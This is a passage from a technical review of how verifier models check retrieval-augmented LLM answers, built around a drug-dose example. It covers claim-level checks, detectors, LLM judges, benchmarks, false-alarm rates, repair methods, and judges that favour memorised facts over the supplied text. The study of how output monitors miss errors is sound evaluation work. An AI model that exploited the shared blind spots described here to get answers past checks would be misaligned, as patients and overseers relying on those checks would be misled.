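Wallat and colleagues suggest adding "model memory" to the list of sources, so that a model has something accurate to cite when it answers from training. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a similar system in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*. The model could cite an extract from the documents, or write out a piece of its own knowledge and cite that with a confidence score.

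Llama 3.1 8B cited its own knowledge more often when the documents only implied the answer than when they stated it outright. It preferred to cite documents both when it knew nothing about a question and when it knew the answer well, and it cited its own knowledge more when it had only a weak grasp of the subject. When it knew the answer well, it may have recalled the answer and attached a document that agreed, or it may have read the document and found that it confirmed what it knew. The study didn't test which.

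The labels were sometimes wrong in the other direction too. Shen and colleagues looked at questions that the documents answered but the model apparently couldn't answer alone. Between 5% and 15% of the references that the models presented as their own knowledge contained the right answer, which suggests the models had reworded a document. Some of these answers could be real memories that the earlier check missed. Training on examples with accurate labels cut the rate from 14.3% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter model, but only from 11.1% to 10.5% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

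## How separate verifier models check an answer

A verifier judges only whether the context supports the answer, so it should accept 20 mg even if the model remembered the figure without using the guideline. Removing or changing the cited passage can reveal where the answer came from. The leading verifiers catch most unsupported claims but also reject many sound ones, so what the system does with a rejected answer matters a lot.

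### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose a nurse asks about a drug and the system writes, "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg. It comes in tablets of 5 mg and 10 mg, and patients should take it in the evening." The guideline agrees about the tablets and the time of day but gives 20 mg as the maximum. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a thorough way to check such an answer:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** Software divides the answer into sentences, and a language model breaks each sentence into single statements. The model doesn't see the context at this stage, so the context can't influence how it words the claims. It has to keep negations, quantities, dates and words like "may".
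2. **Make each claim self-contained.** "It comes in 5 mg tablets" needs the drug's name in place of "it". Otherwise a line about another drug could appear to support it.
3. **Select the evidence.** Software cuts the context into overlapping windows of 25 sentences, and a judge model compares the claim with each window. Searching for the few passages most similar to the claim is cheaper but can miss the one that matters.
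4. **Classify the claim.** For each window, the judge decides whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't contain it.
5. **Combine the windows.** A claim counts as contradicted if any window contradicts it. Otherwise it counts as supported if any window supports it, and as absent if none does. The judge then reads the whole context and can change the label.
6. **Combine the claims.** One contradicted or absent claim is enough to flag the whole answer. Verifiers that produce scores instead of labels compare a combined score with a threshold.

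The final reading of the whole context helps when the evidence is scattered. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a claim about extending a free trial depends on three sentences that no single window contains. On a set of 408 answers, this reading raised the share of faulty answers caught from 65.5% to 71.8% and caused few extra false alarms. On a larger set, it also caught more faulty answers, but it caused enough extra false alarms that F1 did not improve.

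Splitting an answer into claims mostly helps to locate the error. When Yu and colleagues replaced the whole procedure with a single prompt, the F1 score for finding faulty answers fell only from 0.776 to 0.727, but the score for marking the faulty words fell from 0.404 to 0.081. *MiniCheck* (2024) also found that its small verifier could check whole sentences without splitting them further. Splitting probably adds little for a one-line answer about a dose, but a system that repairs longer answers has to identify which part is wrong.

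### The weakest claim and the average

A verifier can get a score for each claim by asking a language model whether the text supports it. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compute

s = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 3% and "No" 72%, the score is 0.04. These scores are not calibrated, so the text may not support 90% of the claims that score 0.9.

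The scores for an answer's *n* claims then have to become one number. Taking the weakest claim gives

S = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ),

while the average is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n. The table uses invented scores for the nurse's answer.

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| The maximum daily dose is 40 mg | 0.04 |
| The drug comes in 5 mg tablets | 0.97 |
| The drug comes in 10 mg tablets | 0.96 |
| Patients should take the drug in the evening | 0.95 |
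| **Average** | **0.73** |
| **Weakest claim** | **0.04** |

With a threshold of 0.5, this answer would pass on its average score but fail on its lowest. Averages also get worse at catching errors as answers get longer. If the answer had 19 sound claims with scores of 0.96, the average would be 0.91 despite the wrong dose. The evaluation tool RAGAS has the same weakness if an operator uses it to approve answers. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGAS as reporting the share of claims that the text supports, which would be 75% for the original answer.

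The weakest-claim rule has a drawback too. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of sound answers that contain ten claims. An operator who uses this rule needs either short answers or a verifier that very rarely rejects a sound claim.

### Small entailment models

One text entails another when the second follows from the first. *MiniCheck* describes a model with 770 million parameters that scores whether a document entails a sentence. The model's training set had 35,000 examples, of which 21,000 came from an existing entailment collection and 14,000 were synthetic.

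The synthetic examples teach the model to check every fact in a sentence. In one method, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim that supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote one document with all of these sentences, which supports the claim, and another with one sentence left out, which usually doesn't. In 2024, the resulting model matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

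When there are several documents, *MiniCheck* uses the highest score, so one supporting document is enough. If the hospital's search returned both an old edition that allows 40 mg and the current one that allows 20 mg, the verifier would accept either dose. Yu and colleagues' rule for combining windows would reject both doses, because each edition contradicts the other's, unless the final reading of the whole context resolved the conflict. Removing old editions from the index would avoid both errors.

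### Token-level detectors

A token-level detector skips the splitting step and marks the unsupported words directly. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained detectors with 150 million and 396 million parameters on RAGTruth, a dataset of about 18,000 answers. The detector reads the context, question and answer together. It estimates the probability that each answer token is unsupported, then joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a marked span. In the nurse's answer, it should mark only "40 mg".

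It is also fast, checking 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. The larger model reached an F1 score of 79.2% for finding faulty answers in RAGTruth, but only 58.9% for marking the faulty words in them. It doesn't show which passage contradicts the answer, so a pharmacist reviewing a flag would have to find that passage.

Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter successor on 145,250 examples in *Beyond Document Grounding*. They made many of the examples by having a language model change a few words in a correct answer, so they knew exactly where each error was. The new detector writes out the unsupported words and the type of error. Its F1 score on RAGTruth is 81.8%, slightly below the 83.9% of an 8-billion-parameter detector from 2024.

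The new detector improved more on other kinds of text. Its F1 score for marking errors in computer code was 0.60, compared with 0.17 for the old one. Two large general models that were given only a prompt scored at most 0.22, mostly because they marked correct new code as unsupported. A detector trained on prose might also do badly on a dosing table, so a hospital should include tables in its tests.

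### Large models as judges

The simplest verifier is a general language model prompted to judge whether the context supports the answer. Early judges of this kind flagged far too many sound answers. In the RAGTruth results that Kovács and Recski collected, GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9% of the faulty answers, but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged were faulty.

Newer models are better balanced. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested an unnamed frontier model on 2,992 claims from 11 datasets. On average, it accepted 79.7% of the supported claims and caught 79.5% of the unsupported ones. They also tested two "decision models", a type released in 2026 that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Both were more lenient, accepting about 89% of supported claims and catching about 67% of unsupported ones.

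GauntletScore combines all three models. It breaks a claim into parts, and evidence against the claim counts only if two models agree on it. The two decision models read every claim, and the frontier model, which is slower and costs more, reads only the claims they don't both confidently accept. The decision models settled 20% of claims without the frontier model and were right on 98.7% of those. GauntletScore accepted 82.5% of supported claims in the sample and caught 77.5% of unsupported ones. It was more lenient than the frontier model alone, but the two were statistically tied overall.

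RT4CHART also relies on a general model, GPT-4o mini by default, and needs no training. Checking 2,675 answers cost $27.93, or about one cent each. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the open-weight model GLM-4.7, RT4CHART caught 99.2% of the faulty answers in that set, up from 92.0%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 78.1% to 66.3%.

### Checking names and numbers

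Jia and colleagues check each name, number and noun phrase separately, because a wrong date or quantity hardly changes the overall meaning of a sentence. For each item, software finds the best matching passage and scores the match in spelling, meaning and numbers. The number score is

|N(s) ∩ N(e)| / |N(s) ∪ N(e)|,

where N(s) is the set of numbers in the item and N(e) the set in the passage. If the answer gives 40 mg and the passage contains only the number 20, the score is 0. But suppose the guideline reads "Start with 5 mg and do not exceed 20 mg a day." A correct maximum of 20 mg then scores 1/2, and so does an incorrect maximum of 5 mg.

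The method also checks whether the support is stable. To expose accidental matches, software removes the best passage, strips out punctuation and makes other small changes, then records the lowest score. This could penalize a correct dose that the guideline states only once, since removing that passage removes all the evidence.

Jia and colleagues then used these scores to train ordinary language models to mark unsupported items. The best, with 13 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 76.9% on RAGTruth. In one of their examples, the context gives the heights of two mountains as 7,823 m and 7,821 m, and the answer wrongly calls the lower one taller. The verifier marked the lower mountain's name and height as unsupported, although the height was correct and the error was in the comparison. It was also slow, taking about 37 seconds per answer in a small test with a 7-billion-parameter model.

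### A verifier that answers the question again

In *CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early design, the verifier writes its own answer instead of judging the original. A large model first answers a question with citations. A smaller model then answers the same question, given only the cited documents. If the large model answers 40 mg but cites a page that says 20 mg, the smaller model should answer 20 mg.

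The verifier worked best when it saw only the cited documents. On questions with lists of answers, the average score for correctness and citation quality was 24.6 without verification, 25.6 when the verifier saw everything the large model had seen, and 27.5 when it saw only the cited documents. A 13-billion-parameter verifier also scored higher than a 70-billion-parameter one from the same family (27.5 against 26.4). Hsu and colleagues chose small verifiers because they expected them to rely less on knowledge from training, though they acknowledge that the verifier and the large model can still make the same mistake.

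Their comparison of the two answers counts shared words, so it has the same weakness as FullCite's repair of inexact quotes. It uses ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words two texts share, and accepts an answer that scores above a threshold of 0.25 or 0.5. The sentences giving 40 mg and 20 mg as the maximum daily dose would score 0.67 and pass, so a hospital using this design should compare the doses directly.

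### Current scores

LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for verifiers, combines 11 human-labeled datasets of claims and documents. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the task as checking whether the context logically supports a statement.

The score is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) writes as

½ · (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)).

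Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught. Guessing scores 50%. The table also shows two kinds of RAGTruth scores, F1 for finding faulty answers and balanced accuracy for checking single claims from RAGTruth answers. These two kinds of scores can't be compared with each other.

| Verifier | Parameters | RAGTruth answers, F1 | RAGTruth claims, balanced accuracy | LLM-AggreFact |
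|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | three models | – | 87.8 | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | – | 90.5 | 79.5 |
| Clef | 27 billion | – | 87.3 | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | – | 89.0 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | – | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | – | – | 77.4 |
| LettuceDetect successor | 2 billion | 81.8 | – | – |
| LettuceDetect, large | 396 million | 79.2 | – | – |
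| Entity verifier | 13 billion | 76.9 | – | – |

The top scores date from November 15, 2026. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by only 0.06 points, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 78.5 to 80.5, so the two are tied. Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells GauntletScore, but they published its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports 77.4% for a former leader that takes about 0.2 seconds per check, and *HalluGuard* reports 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model from 2025. The current leaders are only about two points ahead of both. On ExpertQA, the leading systems all score between 59% and 61%, not far above guessing. Questions from hospital staff may be more like ExpertQA's questions from experts than like news summaries.

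A detector's high score on artificial errors is a poor guide to how well it detects real ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that all five detectors it tested had F1 scores above 0.8 on HaluEval, a benchmark of constructed errors, but about 0.7 or lower on errors that models had made naturally in RAG answers. Scores were 0.09 to 0.23 lower on contexts of more than 5,000 characters than on short ones.

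The human labels are also incomplete. When annotators rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. On the new labels, LettuceDetect caught 23.3% of the faulty answers. Yu and colleagues then revised the whole RAGTruth test set and found 1.68 times as many faulty answers as before. One summary changed "100 people", of whom 5 were crew, to "100 passengers and 5 crew". About 8% of the newly marked errors looked like overrides, such as changing a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to "John Doe".

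RT4CHART scored 84.5% on these revised labels, and LettuceDetect scored 68.1%. The comparison may favour RT4CHART because a language model selected the answers the researchers reviewed, and RT4CHART also uses a language model to judge answers.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good verifier can give mostly false alarms if overrides are rare. In a made-up example, a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are overrides. If its verifier catches 80% of the overrides and wrongly flags 10% of the other answers, it flags 40 overrides and 95 other answers.

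| | Overrides | Other answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Released | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are right. The verifier is still useful because it cuts the share of overrides among released answers from 5% to about 1.2%. The strongest models produce close to 10 overrides per 1,000 answers when they get one clear document. At 10 per 1,000, the verifier would catch 8 overrides and raise 99 false alarms, so about 7% of its flags would be right.

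The RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact shows the same effect in real data. It has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore flagged 90.8% of the unsupported claims and 15.1% of the supported ones. That is about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false alarms, so about a third of its flags were correct. One of its decision models, used alone, had a lower balanced accuracy (85.8% instead of 87.8%), but nearly half of its flags were correct because it flagged fewer supported claims. Some of the false alarms are probably real errors that the annotators missed.

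Mulakkayala and colleagues compared a Qwen2.5-32B verifier with human labels on 6,921 claims from answers that a detector had already flagged. The verifier rejects any claim that scores below a threshold. Changing the threshold shifts the balance between misses and false alarms but may not solve the problem.

| Threshold | Claims rejected | Correctly rejected | Share of rejections that were right | Share of unsupported claims caught |
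|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 | 46% | 79% |
| 0.50 | 2,584 | 1,035 | 40% | 86% |
| 0.90 | 3,315 | 1,098 | 33% | 91% |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 catches 146 more unsupported claims but also rejects 1,119 more supported ones. Even at 0.10, more than half of the rejected claims were supported.

The effect of a threshold also depends on the task. At 0.50, the verifier rejected 34.3% of the claims in summaries but 49.6% of those in answers to questions. An operator should therefore set a separate threshold for each type of task, using labelled answers from its own system.

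### What to do with an answer that fails

When a verifier rejects a claim, the system can delete the claim, replace it with text from the source, rewrite it, ask the model for a new answer, refuse to answer, or send the answer to a person. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested deletion, replacement and rewriting on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. Their verifier rejected 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in these answers.

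With replacement, software looked for the most similar piece of source text and deleted the claim if it found nothing suitable. With rewriting, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote a new version, and the system used replacement or deletion if that failed. Before accepting any new text, the system checked it for numbers, dates and names that weren't in the source and ran the verifier again.

| Measure (%) | No repair | Delete | Replace | Rewrite |
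|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Text kept, answers with marked errors | 100 | 61.9 | 71.9 | 77.7 |
| Text kept, answers without marked errors | 100 | 74.6 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| Still judged faulty by Qwen2.5-32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Still judged faulty by Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

Deletion removed more unsupported content than any other method, but also more sound content. Human annotators had found no errors in 176 of the answers, yet the system edited 83.5% of them. Deletion removed about a quarter of their text, while rewriting removed a tenth. Some of those edits may have been justified, because RAGTruth's labels are incomplete.

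One claim reads, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source mentions the possible prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removes both, while rewriting it leaves "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacing a claim can go badly wrong. The software replaced a claim about a restaurant's classy atmosphere with a sentence about its overwhelming menu, and this still counts as text kept.

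The ranking of the three methods is more reliable than the percentages. Three judge models produced the same ranking, but they judged single answers poorly. Before any repair, they labeled only 2% to 26% of the answers without marked errors as clean, and one of them labeled at least 94% of answers faulty under every method. Nobody assessed whether the repaired answers were still useful, which matters because a system that deletes everything would score perfectly on a measure of unsupported content.

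For the nurse's question, deleting the 40 mg claim would leave two correct sentences about tablets and timing but no dose. If the verifier rejects the claim that answers the user's question, the system should refuse or show the guideline's own sentence. Showing the sentence is more helpful, as long as it is about the right drug.

Asking the model again without changing the prompt is risky, because the model's prior knowledge is likely to produce the same dose. Each retry also gives the verifier another chance to miss an override. If the model overrides the guideline every time, and the verifier independently misses 20% of overrides, at least one of three attempts will pass in about 49% of cases. The risk is lower if the verifier tends to give similar answers the same verdict. Hsu and colleagues' system changed the prompt between attempts by keeping the parts on which the two models agreed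 and adding new documents. It stopped after four rounds, but then released the last answer even if it had failed the check. A system that gives doses should refuse to answer at that point.

Sending flagged answers to a pharmacist avoids automatic edits, but 95 of the 135 answers sent in the invented example would be sound. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms take up experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker. Showing the pharmacist the claim beside the relevant passage would speed up each review.

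A hospital might want to send a claim to the pharmacist only when the retrieved text contradicts it, and refuse automatically when the text doesn't give the dose. Current verifiers may not distinguish these two cases well enough. On the revised RAGTruth labels, 62.9% of the answers RT4CHART labelled as contradicting their context actually did. It found 40.9% of all the answers that contradicted their context, so many contradicted doses would never reach the pharmacist.

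## When the verifier trusts its own knowledge

Suppose the guideline gives 20 mg, but the answering model and the verifier both learned 40 mg in training. The verifier may accept an answer of 40 mg because that matches its training, and the nurse then receives the override as a checked answer. Or it may reject an answer of 20 mg, although that is the dose in the guideline. If the system then asks for a new answer, it may get 40 mg.

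An early sign of this problem came from tests of entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B pairs of sentences in which the first had been changed so that the second almost never followed from it. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply that Bush is a politician from Texas. The models were about twice as likely to say wrongly that the second sentence followed if they already judged it true. Telling them to ignore what they remembered changed little.

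### Errors that coincide

Suppose the answering model overrides the guideline on 50 of 1,000 questions, and the verifier would accept the remembered dose on 100 of the 1,000. If the two groups are unrelated, the verifier accepts about a tenth of the overrides, or about five. If both models remember the same doses, it accepts many more.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models accepting the same false claim, which also works for this case:

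joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ is the share of questions on which the first model overrides (5%), p₂ is the share on which the verifier would accept the remembered dose (10%), and ρ is the correlation between the two events. The table shows the result for several invented values of ρ.

| Correlation | Overrides released per 1,000 questions | Share of overrides caught |
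|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these rates) | 50 | 0% |

The verifier's own error rate is 10% in every row, so testing the verifier alone wouldn't reveal the difference. Public benchmarks have a similar problem. Only about 8% of the errors that Yu and colleagues added to RAGTruth looked like overrides, so a verifier that catches most misreadings could score well on it and still miss most overrides.

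### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. They also used one model's answers to grade the others, which marked shared mistakes as correct and inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader.

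Models in *RefusalBench* tended to pass their own outputs more often, which is one reason to use a different model as the verifier. Choosing one from another model family, as is usually advised, may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, mainly with simple classifiers that read each model's internal vectors and predict whether a claim is true. Pairing models across families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

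The formula explains why, since correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest. The shared-error rate also ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so measuring it for the pair in use is more informative than checking that the models come from different companies.

Neither study tested documents that contradicted what the models had learned, and the results could be worse in that case. If the ordinary limit is 40 mg and the hospital sets a stricter one, two good models from different companies will probably both have learned 40 mg, because that figure is generally correct.

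### Swapped reference answers

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, January 2026) is the most direct test of this failure. The researchers gave 13 judge models questions from four sets, each with a short reference answer and a candidate answer written as a sentence. The judges had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a false one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible one written by GPT-5.

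GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any set. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ, while the version trained to reason before answering lost 13.8.

These figures combine the two errors in the dose example. If the swapped reference is 20 mg, a candidate of 40 mg is an override and a candidate of 20 mg is grounded. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts on SciQ for each kind of candidate.

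| Judge | Override accepted, random swap | Grounded answer rejected, random swap | Override accepted, plausible swap | Grounded answer rejected, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.8 | 67.9 | 11.7 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 86.0 | 6.3 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.9 | 69.7 | 36.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 52.9 | 59.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.1 | 85.3 | 36.6 | 18.2 |
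| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 25.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

The plausible swaps are more like a choice between 20 mg and 40 mg. On these, GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting grounded answers, which would annoy the nurse. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B mostly erred by accepting overrides, which is more dangerous. Some of this is ordinary bad judging, since Qwen2.5-72B also accepted 31% of the plausible wrong answers when the reference was true.

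Most judges had their largest drops on SciQ. On PopQA, random swaps lowered GPT-4o's score by 27.1 points and GPT-5's by only 0.4. The drops were also larger when the false reference named a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly. A judge would probably favor its own knowledge over the text when checking a long-established dose.

To test whether the judges' knowledge was responsible, Lee and colleagues took questions where a judge's answer differed from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the new reference. The gap between original and swapped references nearly disappeared, so the judges can follow a changed reference when it matches their own answer.

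This result is weaker evidence than it seems. On these questions, the judges graded about as well with the *original* reference, even though it disagreed with their own answers. They may have had low confidence in those answers, or the disagreement may have been slight. In one example, the reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism".

The researchers also tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows the loss of accuracy on SciQ in percentage points.

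| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Judge only by the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reason step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reason several times and take the majority | 65.4 | 11.8 |

Reasoning improved the judge's verdicts on plausible swaps but worsened them on random ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the judge had appealed to its own knowledge in all of them. In one, the reference and the candidate answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge objected that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the candidate incorrect.

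A verifier in a RAG system usually reads a passage, not a two-word reference. Xie and colleagues found that models accept a false answer more readily when a whole passage supports it, so these drops may overstate the problem for a verifier that reads the full guideline.

### Verdicts before and after evidence

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, June 2026) did use longer evidence. Seven models repeatedly judged claims from fact-checking collections as true or false without any evidence. The researchers called a model confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. Models that had been wrong then received accurate evidence, and models that had been right received false evidence written by GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed to match the evidence.

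| Model | Confident and wrong, true evidence | Uncertain and wrong, true evidence | Confident and right, false evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 67.0 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.7 | 60.0 | 43.7 |
| Phi-4 | 42.8 | 58.6 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4 | 27.3 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.7 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8 | 40.2 | 70.1 |

Sun and colleagues count a change in the last column as a failure because a fact-checker should be right about the world. A groundedness verifier should instead follow the text in all three columns. Every model did badly by that standard. Even with accurate evidence, none corrected more than 44% of its confident mistakes. All seven corrected uncertain mistakes more often, although the difference was tiny for Mistral.

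Five of the seven models changed a confident verdict more often for false evidence than for true evidence, so trust in their own knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The false evidence, written by GPT-4o, may have been plainer than the true evidence from real sources, in which case some of the uncorrected mistakes are reading errors.

On claims about events after their training, Llama 3 8B corrected 94.8% of its confident mistakes, while Phi-4 corrected only 24.4%. But all of these claims were true, so a model that tends to answer "true" would score well without reading carefully.

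*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025), a smaller study of Llama 3.1 8B, found more reassuring results but tested something different. It first asked the model to judge 500 claims from memory. The model answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of them, and its verdicts matched those of a full system with retrieved evidence in only 31.2% of cases. When the model refuted a claim from memory, the full system agreed 81% of the time, though that system refuted two thirds of all claims.

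They then had the model write imaginary articles for or against each claim and used them to search for evidence. The searches returned quite different documents, but the share of each verdict shifted by at most four percentage points. Verdicts on individual claims could have changed in both directions and cancelled out. The experiment also biased only the search, not the verifier's beliefs, so it is weak evidence about whether a verifier would accept a remembered 40 mg.

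Judges can also rely too heavily on the prompt. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reviews studies in which judges followed misleading scores or false assurances in the prompt, and reports similar behavior in its own tests of whether documents are current. A verifier that rejects the guideline's dose might still accept a note saying that an old edition is in force.

### Remedies

**Trained entailment models** have some support from a test with conflicting knowledge. *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) tested several detectors on the passages from Xie and colleagues. When the passage contradicted what a model had presumably learned, the AUC of a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell only from 0.981 to 0.954, and that of a much smaller entailment model fell from 0.974 to 0.934. The AUC fell further, from 0.974 to 0.851, for a detector that reads a language model's internal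 state and uses that model's own knowledge as its main standard. The test didn't include a large general model as judge or establish what each verifier knew. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a small entailment graph matched a large judge at finding errors in grounded text, which makes the approach more attractive but doesn't address conflicting knowledge.

**Hiding names** should make recall harder. Software could replace the drug's name with "drug A" in both the guideline and the answer. McKenna and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3.5, using a score on which 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With the original names, the model scored 85 when relying on memory would give the right verdict and 11 when it would give the wrong one. With labels such as "location X" in place of names, the first score fell to 67 and the second rose to 19.

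Two other studies found benefits from hiding names, but neither tested cases where the text conflicts with the model's knowledge. *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (Suntwal, Paul and colleagues, 2019) reports that replacing names raised a fact-checking model's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset by over 10%. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues trained models from scratch on text without names. At 1.7 billion parameters, this raised accuracy at detecting hallucinations from 68.1% to 77.2%. They left numbers visible, and a dose checker also has to preserve them in some form. If software replaced each distinct number with its own label, the verifier could no longer add up four doses of 5 mg.

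**Asking the verifier for a quote before its verdict** might help, but this is untested when the source contradicts the verifier's own knowledge. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. When they gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence, their lists usually included evidence against that verdict. A verifier might similarly quote "20 mg" from the source and still approve an answer that says 40 mg. The quote would at least let software compare the two numbers without relying on the verdict.

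**Asking about the opposite claim** can expose some errors without human labels. If a verifier accepts both 20 mg and 40 mg as the maximum, at least one verdict must be wrong. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, after they corrected for a tendency to say yes, this kind of check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models' answers shared, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a verifier with a firm belief in 40 mg, which would accept 40 mg and reject 20 mg without contradicting itself.

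The hospital can also detect that failure with the test that changes 20 mg to 15 mg in a copy of the guideline, by asking the verifier whether the altered copy supports each figure. A verifier that accepts 20 mg would pass an override, and one that rejects 15 mg would block a grounded answer.

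## When the retrieved text is wrong

Refusal instructions, citation checks and verifiers all make a system more likely to give answers that agree with the retrieved text, but none of them tests whether the text is true. If a drug's maximum dose is 40 mg but the guideline misprints it as 20 mg, a model that follows the instruction will answer 20 mg. The citation check will pass because the quoted sentence is in the guideline, and the verifier will accept the answer because it matches that sentence.

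In May 2024, Google's search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce, advice taken from a joke in a forum thread. Pham Van and Tran (2026) use this case in *Don't Pick a Winner* to argue that a system shouldn't decide in advance which source to trust. Citations give little protection. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial RAG systems. Excluding questions planted to expose gaps in the documents, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's came with retrieved passages. The systems answered even though most of those passages didn't settle the question.

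### The threshold for answering

Pham Van and Tran give a system +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. If an answer has probability r of being right, giving it earns r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1 on average. This score is positive only if r is above 1/2, so the system should refuse when r is below 1/2.

A wrong dose usually does more harm than a right one does good. If a wrong answer costs L points instead of one, the average becomes r − L(1 − r), and answering pays only if

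r > L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 80% when L = 4 and 95% when L = 19. The rule requires the real probability, which a model's own confidence may not match. GPT-4o, for example, was overconfident on *ClashEval*'s drug questions.

For an answer taken from the text, r depends heavily on *context reliability* (π), the share of cases in a given deployment in which the context's answer is correct.

### Fixed rules and the best possible score

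Many systems apply one rule to every question, such as "follow the text". If S(1) is the rule's average score when the text is right and S(0) its average when the text is wrong, its overall score is

S = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

which is a straight line in π.

In a hypothetical case, following the text scores +0.7 when the text is right and −0.7 when it is wrong, while answering from memory scores 0.1 either way. If the text is right with probability π, following it scores 1.4π − 0.7 on average, which equals the score from memory when π = 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57.

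| Context reliability π | Follow the text | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
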